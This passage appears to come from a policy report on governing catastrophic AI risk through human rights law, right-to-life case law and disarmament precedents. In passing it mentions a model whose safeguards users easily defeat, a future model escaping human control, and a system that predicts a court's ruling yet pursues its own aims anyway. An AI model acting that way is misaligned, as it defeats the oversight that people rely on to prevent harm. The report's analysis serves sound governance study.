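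The account is persuasive about rights but applies only partly to catastrophic risk. A government with reach and technological power could stop a company from releasing a model that helps make biological weapons, whether or not that government respected free speech. China could therefore be a useful partner against some catastrophes while failing Risse's third condition. That condition matters more if the danger is a government that uses advanced AI to make its own rule permanent. The UN panel gives a related warning that concentrated AI capabilities could enable "authoritarian capture".

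Risse also says that all three jurisdictions have ratified human rights law. They disagree, however, about what that law includes. China has never ratified the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, and the United States has never ratified the one on economic, social and cultural rights. An appeal to "human rights" can therefore mean protection from the state to one government and a share in the benefits of technology to another.

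His own proposals would serve both causes. He wants compulsory reporting of serious AI failures, modelled on aviation, and a fund to help poorer countries govern AI. He would also ban fully autonomous decisions to kill and the export of AI for mass surveillance. He would welcome a worldwide moratorium on frontier development, but admits that this is only "a wish" without a plan for achieving it.

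### States without frontier laboratories

Defenders of rights language reply that it wins over states with no frontier industry, which may see little benefit in a treaty about other countries' models. Many of these states had no part in earlier efforts. In 2024 the secretary-general's advisory body on AI examined seven initiatives from outside the UN and found that 118 states belonged to none of them. Seven states belonged to all of them, but one of the initiatives was a G7 statement, so only G7 members could belong to all seven.

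The UN panel's report gives 118 as the number of countries outside major AI governance discussions, citing a UN trade and development publication. That figure is now out of date, because 163 delegations came to Geneva within days of the report's release. Attendance is a weak measure of participation, though. According to the same report, fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy, and even most rich governments lack the technical staff to keep up with the technology.

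Rights language appeals to these states mainly where it promises them a share of the benefits. In February 2026, Uruguay's delegate, speaking for China and the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, asked for "fair inclusion" and better access to education and health. The Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026), by contrast, wanted the Dialogue to start from international human rights law and work closely with the High Commissioner's office. A government that buys surveillance systems from abroad may support the delegate's requests but resist the coalition's.

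These states cannot make up for the absence of the United States or China, but a system for preventing catastrophe would need their cooperation. Unless inspectors had access to data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Brazil, a developer could move a dangerous training run there. Poorer countries also have their own reasons to want safer models, because they are more exposed to the misuse of AI and have fewer means of limiting the damage.

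An offer of computing time, training or money could persuade a government to accept inspections that it would otherwise see as a service to richer states. Guterres's Global Fund might pay for some of this help. The Dialogue's mandate covers both capacity and safety, but it does not make help with capacity depend on safety commitments.

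## The right to life as a duty to prevent catastrophe

Governments at the UN are discussing what they might agree to do about dangerous AI. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that states already have a legal duty to regulate it, because human rights law protects the right to life. If this is right, people could challenge a government's inaction without waiting for a treaty on frontier models.

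The right to life prohibits states from killing people arbitrarily. It also gives states a positive obligation to protect people from other dangers, including those that private companies create. Human rights treaties do not bind those companies directly. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should avoid harming people, but the principles are not legally binding. A human rights claim about a dangerous model would therefore usually have to be brought against the government that failed to regulate it.

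No government can prevent every death, so courts limit the obligation. The usual test comes from *Osman v. United Kingdom*, a 1998 case about police protection. The European Court of Human Rights asked whether the authorities "knew or ought to have known" of a real and immediate risk to life, and whether they took reasonable measures within their powers. Because of the words "ought to have known", officials cannot escape responsibility by ignoring a danger.

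### Foreseeable threats and weapons of mass destruction

The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36*, adopted in 2018, is the fullest statement of the obligation. The Committee is a body of independent experts that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The Committee's general comments carry weight with courts and governments but are not binding.

The Committee requires states to protect life from "all reasonably foreseeable threats", including threats from private companies. A state can breach this duty even if nobody dies. States must take reasonable measures, but not ones that would burden them disproportionately. The Committee also says they should prepare for disasters such as "massive cyberattacks" that disrupt essential services.

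The passage on weapons of mass destruction is the closest parallel to AI catastrophe. States must take "all necessary measures" to stop such weapons from spreading, including to terrorists and other non-state actors. Unlike the general duty, this one has no stated exception for disproportionate burdens. The Committee had already counted nuclear weapons "among the greatest threats to the right to life" in its 1984 *CCPR General Comment No. 14*, decades before states adopted a treaty banning them.

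But the Committee ties this duty to states' existing international obligations. According to InDepthNews, the treaties it cites include the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no rules on AI models. A government could argue that a general-purpose assistant is not a weapon and that controlling pathogens and laboratory equipment is enough to meet the duty. On the other hand, a model that makes biological weapons much easier to produce plainly affects their spread. The general comment does not settle whether the duty covers such models.

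### A rubbish tip in Istanbul and a mudslide in the Caucasus

In 1991 experts told a Turkish court that a rubbish tip in Istanbul could explode because it had no system for releasing methane. The city council opposed both a recommendation to bring the tip up to standard and a later attempt to close it temporarily. In 1993 the tip exploded and killed nine relatives of Maşallah Öneryıldız, who lived nearby in a house built without permission.

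In 2004 the European Court of Human Rights found that Turkey had violated the right to life. The government had argued that there was no immediate danger and that slums and waste were matters of general policy. The court found that the risk existed long before the experts described it and could only have grown while the waste tip operated unchanged. It held that the authorities knew or ought to have known of the risk and could have installed a gas-extraction system without diverting excessive resources.

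The judgment also sets out a state's duties before anything goes wrong. The state must regulate the licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities, require operators to take practical safety measures, and inform the public. A legislator could use this list as the outline of a law on frontier models.

Turkey had also failed to hold officials to account for the deaths. Its courts had given two mayors suspended fines of about €9.70 each for neglecting their duties. But the European judges refused to choose Istanbul's urban policy or to impose an "impossible or disproportionate burden" on its authorities. They also held that victims' families have no right to have any particular person prosecuted or convicted.

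In *Budayeva and Others v. Russia* (2008), the court extended these principles to natural disasters. In the year before a mudslide hit the town of Tyrnauz in July 2000, a monitoring agency and a local official sent the regional government four warnings. The government provided no money to repair a damaged dam and did not set up the observation posts the agency had requested. Eight people died, according to InforMEA, a database of environmental law.

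The European Court of Human Rights again found a breach of the right to life. Only one of the applicants had lost a relative, but the judges accepted the others' complaints because the mudslide had threatened their physical safety. They gave governments more latitude over natural hazards than over man-made ones, which would help anyone bringing a complaint about AI, since its risks are man-made.

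In both cases, officials had received specific warnings about an existing hazard in one place, and engineers knew how to reduce it. Both cases reached the European Court of Human Rights only after people had died.

### Climate change and dangers that build up slowly

Climate change is a closer comparison for AI because the danger affects everyone and much of the harm lies in the future. In *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), four older women and an association with more than 2,000 members, average age 73, complained that Switzerland was doing too little to limit climate change. The European Court decided in the association's favour, holding that the right to respect for private and family life includes effective state protection from serious effects of climate change on people's lives, health and well-being. Switzerland had not set a national limit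 on emissions, through a carbon budget or otherwise, and had not acted in time. Its courts had also denied the association a proper hearing.

The judges refused to treat the four women as victims because they did not meet an "especially high threshold" for individuals. They let the association act for its members but kept their ban on complaints brought purely in the public interest. The applicants had also relied on the right to life, but the court found no separate breach of it. It allowed Switzerland wide discretion over how to cut emissions but much less over whether to set adequate goals. International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)* describes the remedy as declaratory and lists the follow-up as in progress in April 2026.

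A court that followed this approach could require a government to have some plan for catastrophic AI risk and leave the details to ministers. But it would have less to judge the plan against than courts had in climate cases, where states had agreed to limits on global warming, supported by decades of research. The nearest equivalent for AI would have been the Seoul summit's abandoned thresholds for severe risk.

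In a July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, held that customary international law requires states to use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate system. Customary law binds states whether or not they have joined a particular treaty. A state can breach this duty by failing to regulate private companies' emissions. The ICJ did not decide whether any particular state had broken the law, and its advisory opinions are not binding. Its reasoning about private companies is useful for AI, but the opinion concerns environmental damage, so a court would have to extend that reasoning to apply it to a dangerous model.

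### A warning from the government's own testers

Suppose a government's safety institute tests a model that the public can already use. The testers tell a minister that the model gives people without specialist training serious help in making a virus that spreads between people, and that users can easily defeat its safeguards. The minister has the power to order changes but does nothing for six months. The country belongs to both the European Convention on Human Rights and the Covenant. A court might reason as follows:

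1. The duty applies, because it covers any activity, public or private, that may put lives at risk.
2. The government knew. Its own testers told it, and their findings carry at least as much authority as the experts' report in Istanbul.
3. The risk was probably real. The government would reply that the testers had measured the model's help and not whether anyone meant to use it. The claimant would need evidence that terrorists had sought such weapons.
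4. It is less certain that the risk was immediate. Almost two years passed between the report and the explosion in Istanbul, so the danger need not be days away. But methane can explode without anyone intending it, while this model needs an attacker.
5. Reasonable measures were available. The minister could have ordered stronger safeguards, restricted access or at least asked for a second test, all at little cost to the state.
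6. The government took none of them. Judges could condemn that more easily than a weak response, which they might accept as a choice between policies.

If an attack followed, the victims' families would have a strong case. Before any attack, the government would probably still have breached its duty as the Human Rights Committee understands it, but a claimant would struggle to get a ruling. If the minister had demanded new safeguards and a second test, that would probably have met the duty, even if some experts wanted the model withdrawn. If the minister had no power to intervene, the complaint would be about the missing law, since a state's primary duty is to have an effective legal framework.

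A warning that a future model might escape human control would be harder to use in court. The testers could describe worrying behaviour in experiments, but unlike the engineers in Istanbul, they could not explain how the model would lead to particular deaths.

Safety institutes could therefore help claimants prove what a government knew. That prospect might also tempt ministers to keep reports vague or secret, or to pay for less testing. The "ought to have known" standard discourages this only if there is enough public information to show what ministers missed. The British institute's letter to Andy Burnham in November 2026 and the UN panel's report are public, but their warnings are too general to establish an immediate risk.

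### Complaints before anyone is a victim

The European Court hears complaints only from victims and those entitled to represent them. If a model could help someone start a pandemic, everybody would be in roughly the same danger, so nobody could show that it threatened them in particular. In 1997 people living near a Swiss nuclear power station lost a case over the renewal of its licence because they had not shown that they faced a specific, grave and imminent danger. That case concerned access to a court, not the right to life, but a government defending its record on AI would probably cite it.

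The best reply relies on the cases of the Tyrnauz survivors and the Swiss association, but neither precedent goes far enough. The survivors had been through a mudslide, and the judges designed their rule on associations specifically for climate change. An association concerned about AI could ask for the same treatment, but the judges would have to widen an exception they had only just created. *Consistent Inconsistencies in the ECtHR's Approach to Victim Status and Locus Standi* (Sefkow-Werner, 2025) criticises the way the court decides who counts as a victim and who may sue on others' behalf.

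### Unknown probabilities and the precautionary principle

Nobody can calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe. Druzin and colleagues therefore apply the precautionary principle, the idea that uncertainty does not justify delaying protection against serious or irreversible harm. They argue that this is now a general principle of international law and that courts and UN bodies already use it to interpret the right to life. They conclude that states must assess and regulate the risk of extinction from AI without waiting for proof.

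The Human Rights Committee tells states to pay "due regard to the precautionary approach", and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights has applied precaution to the right to life where serious damage is possible but uncertain. Both statements are about the environment, and it is scholars who extend them to AI.

*Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), a precedent cited for a duty to prevent catastrophe under the right to life, gives that duty less support than it seems to. The UN Human Rights Committee found that Australia had violated Torres Strait Islanders' rights to home, family life and culture, but not their right to life, partly because there was still time to protect them from the dangers of sea-level rise 10 to 15 years ahead. A government could likewise argue that there is still time to protect people from AI systems that do not exist yet.

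Precaution also comes in stronger and weaker versions. The strongest would make developers prove that a model is safe before releasing it. Druzin and colleagues think this makes sense for AI but accept that it lacks sufficient international support. In a 2010 case about pulp mills, the ICJ declined to treat precaution as reversing the burden of proof. The weakest version permits states to regulate under uncertainty but does not require them to. It could protect a government that chooses to regulate from a challenge under trade law.

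Critics such as the law professor John McGinnis object that AI's benefits are certain and substantial, while experts disagree about whether it poses an existential risk. The right to life can also support this objection, because delaying a system that finds new medicines could lead to deaths. In response, Druzin and colleagues cite Cass Sunstein, an influential critic of the precautionary principle who accepts a form of it for potentially catastrophic risks whose probability nobody can estimate. Sunstein still wants regulators to choose the least costly effective response, which supports compulsory testing more clearly than it supports a halt to development.

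Causation would remain a problem after an attack. The government could argue that the attacker would have succeeded with a different model or a textbook. The judges in Öneryıldız's case found it enough that defective regulation had "played a part in the sequence of events", and did not require Turkey's failures to be the only cause of the deaths. Claimants would still have to show that the model contributed, which might be impossible if the attacker had deleted the records.

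### People abroad and people not yet born

An AI model released in California could contribute to deaths in Kenya. The Human Rights Committee says states must regulate activities on their territory, including those of companies, that have a "direct and reasonably foreseeable impact" on the right to life of people abroad. Northeastern University School of Law's *UN Human Rights Committee Clarifies, Expands Guidance on Right to Life* (2018) suggests that this arguably widens the usual test, from whether a state controls the person affected to whether it controls that person's enjoyment of the right.

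The European Court is more cautious. On the day of the Swiss judgment, it rejected a complaint by young people in Portugal against 32 other countries, because the applicants were outside those countries' jurisdiction. The Committee's view is also of little use against the two states that matter most. The United States has ratified the Covenant but denies that it applies outside American territory, and has not accepted the procedure for individual complaints. China has not ratified the Covenant. Druzin and colleagues point out that the right to life is also part of customary law, which binds both countries, but customary law does not give a family in Kenya a court in which to sue either of them.

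Future generations raise a different difficulty, because people who do not exist cannot bring a claim. For extinction, lawyers can partly avoid this by relying on the rights of living people, who would die too. Those rights would justify strong precautions, but they would not reflect what many longtermists consider the largest loss, all the lives that would never begin.

The Human Rights Committee mentions future generations in connection with the environment, and the judges in the Swiss case stressed sharing burdens fairly between generations, but the association in that case was acting for living members. Verfassungsblog's *In Dubio Pro Futura* (2022) makes the more radical suggestion that, where the law allows several acceptable answers, courts choose the one most favourable to humanity's future. This would help in a case about an unclear duty to regulate AI, but both sides could claim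 to be defending the future. The government might say that faster AI research would prevent the next pandemic, and a judge would have no good way to compare that prediction with the claimant's.

### Security decisions and late judgments

Courts often defer to governments on security. In 2002 Chechen separatists took almost a thousand people hostage in a Moscow theatre, and Russian forces used a gas that killed 125 hostages. According to Dipublico's *Important Cases Against Russia before the European Court*, the judges found no violation in the decision to use force and gas, but they found that Russia had planned and carried out the rescue badly.

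That distinction helps a claimant in the testers example, because a minister with six months to consider a report deserves less deference than a commander during a siege. Secrecy is harder to overcome, because a claimant might never learn the results of classified tests like those the United States ordered in 2026. Öneryıldız's case supports a right to information about dangerous activities, but courts are unlikely to order the publication of details that would help someone make a virus.

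Courts are also slow. The Swiss women first approached their authorities in November 2016 and won in April 2024. ChatGPT was released during that time, over a year before they won. The European Court can order interim measures when there is an imminent risk of irreparable harm, but it mostly does so to stop deportations. A national court could perhaps suspend a model's release more quickly if domestic law gave it that power, but this wouldn't help once the weights were public.

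Compensation and prosecution come too late if the harm is irreversible, and so do the Framework Convention's remedies for people whose rights AI has violated. A judgment after a smaller disaster might prevent a larger one, but people would already have died. *The future of human rights* draws on climate change and autonomous weapons to argue that current human rights institutions are not ready for existential risk.

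Outside the courts, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council in September that advanced AI could pose an existential risk, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). Prothom Alo's *AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity'* reports that he called for independent verification and for countries that host or supply AI companies to agree on red lines. He also raised AI's effects on employment practices in the same speech, so he evidently did not think that taking extinction seriously meant neglecting present harms. But he was asking for new commitments, and there is no sign yet that a government has regulated frontier models because it believed the right to life already required it.

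### Human rights as a backstop for narrower rules

Ondrej Bajgar, an AI researcher at Oxford, and Jan Horenovsky, of Charles University's law faculty in Prague, would put the duty on companies. In *Narrow Rules are not Enough* (2022), published on Verfassungsblog as part of an online debate about longtermism and the law, they argue that legislators cannot foresee every way in which autonomous AI might cause harm. Detailed rules would remain the main form of regulation, but producers would also have a general legal duty to prevent their systems from violating human rights, and would be liable if they failed.

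The duty would cover negative rights, which protect people from interference, such as the right not to be killed. It would exclude positive rights such as education, which Bajgar and Horenovsky regard as the state's responsibility. The system would work like this:

1. An international convention lists the protected rights, starting with those that most countries already accept.
2. A court-like body decides whether particular behaviour by an AI system violates them.
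3. Developers use its decisions, along with existing case law, to train systems to predict how it would judge a planned action.
4. The AI system rejects any plan that the body would probably find unlawful.
5. If it causes a violation anyway, the producer is liable.

Under the backstop, a company could not defend itself by saying that no specific rule had mentioned a danger, even if that danger was missing from the EU's list of systemic risks. The same duty would cover a household robot that injured someone and a far more capable system that shut down a hospital's network. In *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, Bajgar and Horenovsky (2022) hope that this could bring together people concerned about present harms and people concerned about long-term harms, who could support the same practical measures for different reasons.

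They acknowledge large gaps in their article, which sets aside military uses, offers no finished technical method and in places assumes that future systems will be good at predicting the effects of their own actions. Good prediction would also not be enough, because a system that pursued its own aims might predict exactly what the court would decide and still carry out the plan.

The proposal is also weak against deliberate misuse. Bajgar and Horenovsky suggest requiring sufficiently powerful systems to have a safety mechanism that blocks violations even when a user requests them. Where that is impractical, the producer would warn users of the risk, and the users would take on the legal responsibility. A warning makes sense for a hospital or a bank, but it would not stop someone who wanted to spread a disease.

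Liability deters companies only up to what they can lose. A developer facing claims for a million deaths would go bankrupt long before paying them all, so it has too little financial reason to guard against the worst outcomes. Governments could require insurance or official approval before release, but they would need specific rules to do so.

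## Humanitarian treaties on nuclear and autonomous weapons

Rights-based rules on AI are only a few years old, so nobody can yet observe their long-term effect on efforts to prevent catastrophe, but disarmament has a longer record. In the 2010s, governments without nuclear weapons grew frustrated with the existing forums, recast the weapons as a humanitarian problem and wrote a treaty to ban them. Critics accused them of damaging the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. Some people now have a similar fear that human rights law will damage the governance of frontier AI.

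### How nuclear weapons became a humanitarian subject

The main agreement on nuclear weapons is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Almost every other country promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return they gained access to civilian nuclear technology and a commitment, in Article VI, that all parties would negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

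By 2010 many of the other parties thought the five had broken their side of the bargain. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where governments negotiate such agreements, works by consensus and had completed nothing since its work on a nuclear test ban in 1996. The NPT's own review conferences, normally held every five years, also work by consensus. Human rights bodies had condemned nuclear weapons since the 1980s without any treaty resulting. The route to a ban had four stages:

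1. In 2010 the NPT review conference expressed deep concern about the "catastrophic humanitarian consequences" of any use of nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers accepted the phrase.
2. In 2013 and 2014 Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences on what a nuclear explosion would do to people. Participants heard that no state or relief agency could cope adequately with the casualties.
3. In December 2016 the UN General Assembly voted by 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to negotiate a ban.
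4. On 7 July 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. The nuclear-armed states stayed away.

This was regime shifting, and it depended on two changes. First, doctors and relief workers could speak about burns and radiation with more authority than generals, which gave countries without nuclear weapons a stronger position than they had in debates about deterrence. Second, the move to the General Assembly removed the veto. Without the move, the humanitarian argument would probably have produced only another expression of concern.

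### A ban without nuclear-armed members

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons entered into force on 22 January 2021. Its parties may not develop, test, possess, host, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or help anyone else to do so. They must also assist victims of nuclear use and testing under their jurisdiction. A nuclear-armed state can destroy its weapons before joining, or join first and destroy them according to an agreed plan. The parties must choose an authority to verify the destruction.

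By December 2026, 101 states had signed or joined the Nuclear Ban Treaty, according to a statement from the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) in nuclear-news' *Exciting conclusion to the Nuclear Ban Treaty review* (2026). Some of these states have signed but not ratified the treaty, so they are not yet bound by it. No NATO members and none of the nine nuclear-armed states have signed or joined.

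The treaty's first review conference ended in early December with an agreed declaration, in which governments promised to challenge the "dangerous fallacy of nuclear deterrence". They also agreed to help communities harmed by nuclear testing but put off creating an international trust fund, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). These governments have no nuclear weapons, so it was easier for them to agree on deterrence than to pay for helping victims.

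### Whether the ban weakened the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The United States, Britain and France announced on the day of the vote that they would never join. They argued that the ban took no account of the security threats that made deterrence necessary and would deepen divisions among states. Other critics feared that it would create a rival forum, and that governments might put their effort into a treaty the nuclear powers ignored and expect less from the one those powers had joined. Some also thought the ban should have required stricter inspections than many of its parties already accepted.

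Supporters reply that the ban carries out the NPT. Article VI of the NPT binds every party, including those without nuclear weapons, to pursue disarmament negotiations, and in 1996 the International Court of Justice interpreted this as a duty to conclude such negotiations. The ban's preamble calls the NPT the cornerstone of the disarmament and non-proliferation system. Parties to the ban must also keep at least the IAEA inspection agreements they had when it took effect for them.

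The legal reply is sound, but it doesn't settle whether the ban did practical damage. If the ban had done such damage, the NPT's review conferences should have begun to fail because of it.

| NPT review conference | Agreed final document? | What decided the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | No, but states extended the treaty indefinitely | Disagreement over the disarmament record |
| 2000 | Yes | Thirteen practical steps towards disarmament |
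| 2005 | No | Disputes over the agenda, earlier disarmament promises and the Middle East |
| 2010 | Yes | A 64-point action plan |
| 2015 | No | A proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction |
| 2022 | No | Russia's occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant |
| 2026 | No | Wording on Iran's nuclear programme |

The NPT review conference failed in 2005, long before the humanitarian campaign, and again in 2015, two years before the ban on nuclear weapons. Goodman (2026) describes each of the three most recent conferences as deadlocked over a single regional issue in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*. The draft that Russia rejected in 2022 acknowledged that the ban existed, so the ban's opponents could evidently accept a mention of it.

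In 2026 the final draft contained a sentence ruling out an Iranian nuclear weapon. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that, according to diplomats, the United States insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran rejected it and objected that an earlier condemnation of American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities had been dropped. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, said other sections had also caused difficulties, so Iran may not have been the only obstacle. But the dispute between two governments that had recently been at war was enough to prevent consensus, whether or not a ban treaty existed.

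The ban did not lead states to leave the NPT either. When the 2026 conference met, North Korea was the only state that had ever announced its withdrawal, in 2003. Leading supporters of the ban, such as Austria, Ireland and Mexico, stayed in the NPT. No government is known to have reduced its work on the NPT because of the ban, although this would be hard to detect. Both treaties held review conferences in 2026, and a small foreign ministry may have had the same two or three diplomats preparing for both. Comparing staff lists and working papers from before and after 2017 would be a better test of whether NPT work declined than looking at attendance.

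The evidence suggests that disarmament talks stalled first and the ban was a response, which is not the order the critics describe. The ban has not broken the deadlock, though, and no nuclear-armed state has given up weapons because of it.

### Autonomous weapons and the second forum

Campaigners and governments have taken a similar approach to autonomous weapons, which can identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 framework treaty with 128 parties and five protocols on particular weapons, including blinding lasers. Each party has a veto. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that the convention's most recent protocol dates from 2003. Løvold campaigns for a treaty at the advocacy group Lex International, whose founder,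 Beatrice Fihn, previously led ICAN.

Discussions on autonomous weapons began there in 2014. In 2023, with no treaty close, supporters of binding rules also took the subject to the General Assembly. That December, the Assembly passed a resolution, with 152 votes in favour, asking the UN secretary-general to collect governments' views. A year later it passed another, with 166 in favour, setting up consultations in New York. Human rights organisations supported the effort throughout, and Human Rights Watch co-founded the Stop Killer Robots coalition. In November 2026 Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called for binding rules to "protect human lives" (quoted in Løvold, 2026, *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*).

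The convention's review conference in November 2026 was the best chance in years to begin negotiating. In September, an expert group had settled on a set of possible elements for an agreement. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed 25 days of talks in 2027, ending with a draft protocol. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested 15 days in each of the next two years. On 29 October, the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the convention's parties to "advance to negotiations".

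### Five days in Geneva

Russia blocked the agenda on the opening Monday. The wording of the proposed mandate then weakened in stages, which Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reconstructs:

| Stage | What the experts would do |
|---|---|
| Start of the conference | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | Either "negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; either a "protocol" or an "instrument" |
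| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Governments adopted the final version on 21 November. The experts will work on a text in 2027 and 2028, and the parties will then decide whether it should be binding. The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, said some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Thöni expected the experts to work out which weapons the law already forbids and which it allows states to regulate.

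Reactions to the result depended on what people had hoped for. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement", but António Guterres had wanted negotiations on binding rules to start by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a binding agreement.

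Russia opposed new rules on the grounds that existing humanitarian law already covered autonomous weapons, while the United States preferred voluntary norms, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Most governments replied that the drafters of that law had not had automated targeting in mind. A similar argument could arise over frontier models. Lawyers who contend that the right to life already obliges states to regulate frontier models want governments to act, but a reluctant government could use the same claim to argue that no new treaty is necessary.

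### Whether the General Assembly moved the talks

The timing offers some support for the idea that pressure from New York helped. The General Assembly's disarmament committee first voted on the subject on 1 November 2023. Later that month the convention's parties told their experts to formulate elements of an instrument, a more definite task than before. In 2026 another vote preceded the move from elements to a text. Governments in Geneva also had reason to worry about losing the subject to another forum. Belgium warned in October that failure to adopt a treaty mandate would "significantly weaken" confidence in the convention.

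But some of the movement had other causes. The experts' mandate was ending, so the parties had to decide something in November whatever happened in New York. The seven countries and Schialer had also published their proposals before the October vote. The second forum probably made it harder to let the talks lapse, and it may explain why even Russia accepted some continuation. It did not secure binding rules, because the states that opposed them in New York could still veto them in Geneva.

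Opposition among the strongest military powers had grown. Only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against the 2024 resolution, but the United States and Israel joined them in the October 2026 vote. The change of government in Washington is a more likely reason for this than irritation with the General Assembly, since the new administration also opposed UN involvement in civilian AI.

The threat to leave the convention is also weaker than the 163 votes suggest, because the October resolution asked for "an instrument" and did not require it to be binding. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* better indicates how many governments might join a separate treaty, although Jurist describes the 98 as either supporting such an instrument or being open to negotiating one.

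Løvold thinks governments that want protection from AI weapons must now pursue it outside the convention. Governments did this when they negotiated bans on anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after talks within the convention had fallen short. Members of the two treaties destroyed large stockpiles, though the United States, Russia and China joined neither. In 2025 Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states began to leave the landmine ban, citing the threat from Russia.

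These talks provide no example of a humanitarian campaign displacing a security agreement. Campaigners and defence officials argued about the same weapons, often in the same room, and the governments that resisted a humanitarian treaty did not offer a stricter security treaty instead.

### How frontier models differ

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for guidance on AI. Most of their lessons come from the early atomic age, the NPT, the IAEA and arms control between the superpowers, so they are more useful for security agreements than for humanitarian bans. Four differences affect how much of the disarmament record applies to frontier AI.

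| | Nuclear weapons | Autonomous weapons | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who develops them | Governments | Armed forces and their suppliers | Mostly private companies |
| Who has them | Nine states | A growing number of armed forces | A few developers; anyone with suitable hardware once the weights are public |
| What inspectors could check | Nuclear material, facilities and missiles | Hardware, but a software update may remove human control | Chips and data centres, but a model's abilities only through testing |
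| Security treaty before the humanitarian or rights treaty | Yes, the NPT | No dedicated treaty | No |

Private ownership of AI complicates enforcement, because a government that signs a treaty must control companies with their own interests. It also gives outsiders a form of pressure that they lacked over nuclear weapons, because AI developers sell to the public around the world and may fear losing customers.

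Verification is the most disputed of these differences. Many of the works in Hatz's review stress that AI is software, changes quickly and has both civilian and military uses. Inspectors cannot find a chip by its radiation, and a published set of model weights has no close nuclear equivalent. Baker, whose work is also in the review, is more optimistic and argues that inspectors could reduce the problem to a level that nuclear arms control has handled successfully if they concentrated on hardware. But checks on hardware would do little about someone who already had the finished model.

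*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme under the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no formal inspection system, until defectors exposed it. The IAEA also failed to discover Iran's secret nuclear programme, which an opposition group revealed in 2002, but the agency could then send inspectors, establish a violation and report it to the Security Council.

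Frontier AI ought to be easier to govern because few actors possess it, and an agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the leading developers. Nuclear history suggests when such an agreement might come. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, as summarised by Hatz, the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy in the 1940s because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The NPT became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading further. The United States and China have no comparable shared view of AI.

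A humanitarian campaign would not necessarily create one. The 2013 and 2014 conferences persuaded many governments without nuclear weapons to support a ban but did not change the policy of the states that had them. Hatz still finds the analogy useful as a source of concepts, warnings and ambitious proposals, none of which requires the two technologies to be alike. She also acknowledges that nobody can test what a different choice would have done.

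### A ban written by countries without developers

A treaty against AI models that give serious help with biological weapons, adopted by 120 countries but not the United States or China, could not stop a company in California from training such a model. But its members could refuse to host the company's data centres, ban sales of the model and bar their public bodies from buying anything else from the company. If the members included large markets, the company might add safeguards or hold the model back to keep its customers there, an influence the nuclear ban has never had over a weapons laboratory.

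The pressure would fail if a company kept the model for its own use, sold it only to its home government, or published the weights, which would leave members trying to block copies. Members would also need their own testers, because a developer seeking access to their markets would have a motive to understate the danger. A treaty of this kind could therefore affect commercial releases well before it affected training or military use.

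Critics would probably accuse the 120 countries of setting up a rival forum, as they accused the countries that negotiated the nuclear ban. The accusation would have less force because frontier AI has no comparable treaty to weaken, whereas the NPT already had nearly universal membership and decades of inspections when the ban was adopted. But supporters would also lose their best reply, since no AI treaty contains a promise like the NPT's Article VI that they could claim to be carrying out.

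### When the humanitarian rule comes first

For frontier AI, the rights treaty has come before any security treaty, which is the opposite of what happened with nuclear weapons. Chemical weapons offer a closer precedent. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited their use but provided no inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997, banned the weapons themselves and created an organisation that can inspect members' facilities. The convention has 193 members, including the United States, Russia and China. When Syria used chemical weapons and failed to cooperate with inspections, the other members suspended some of its rights under the convention.

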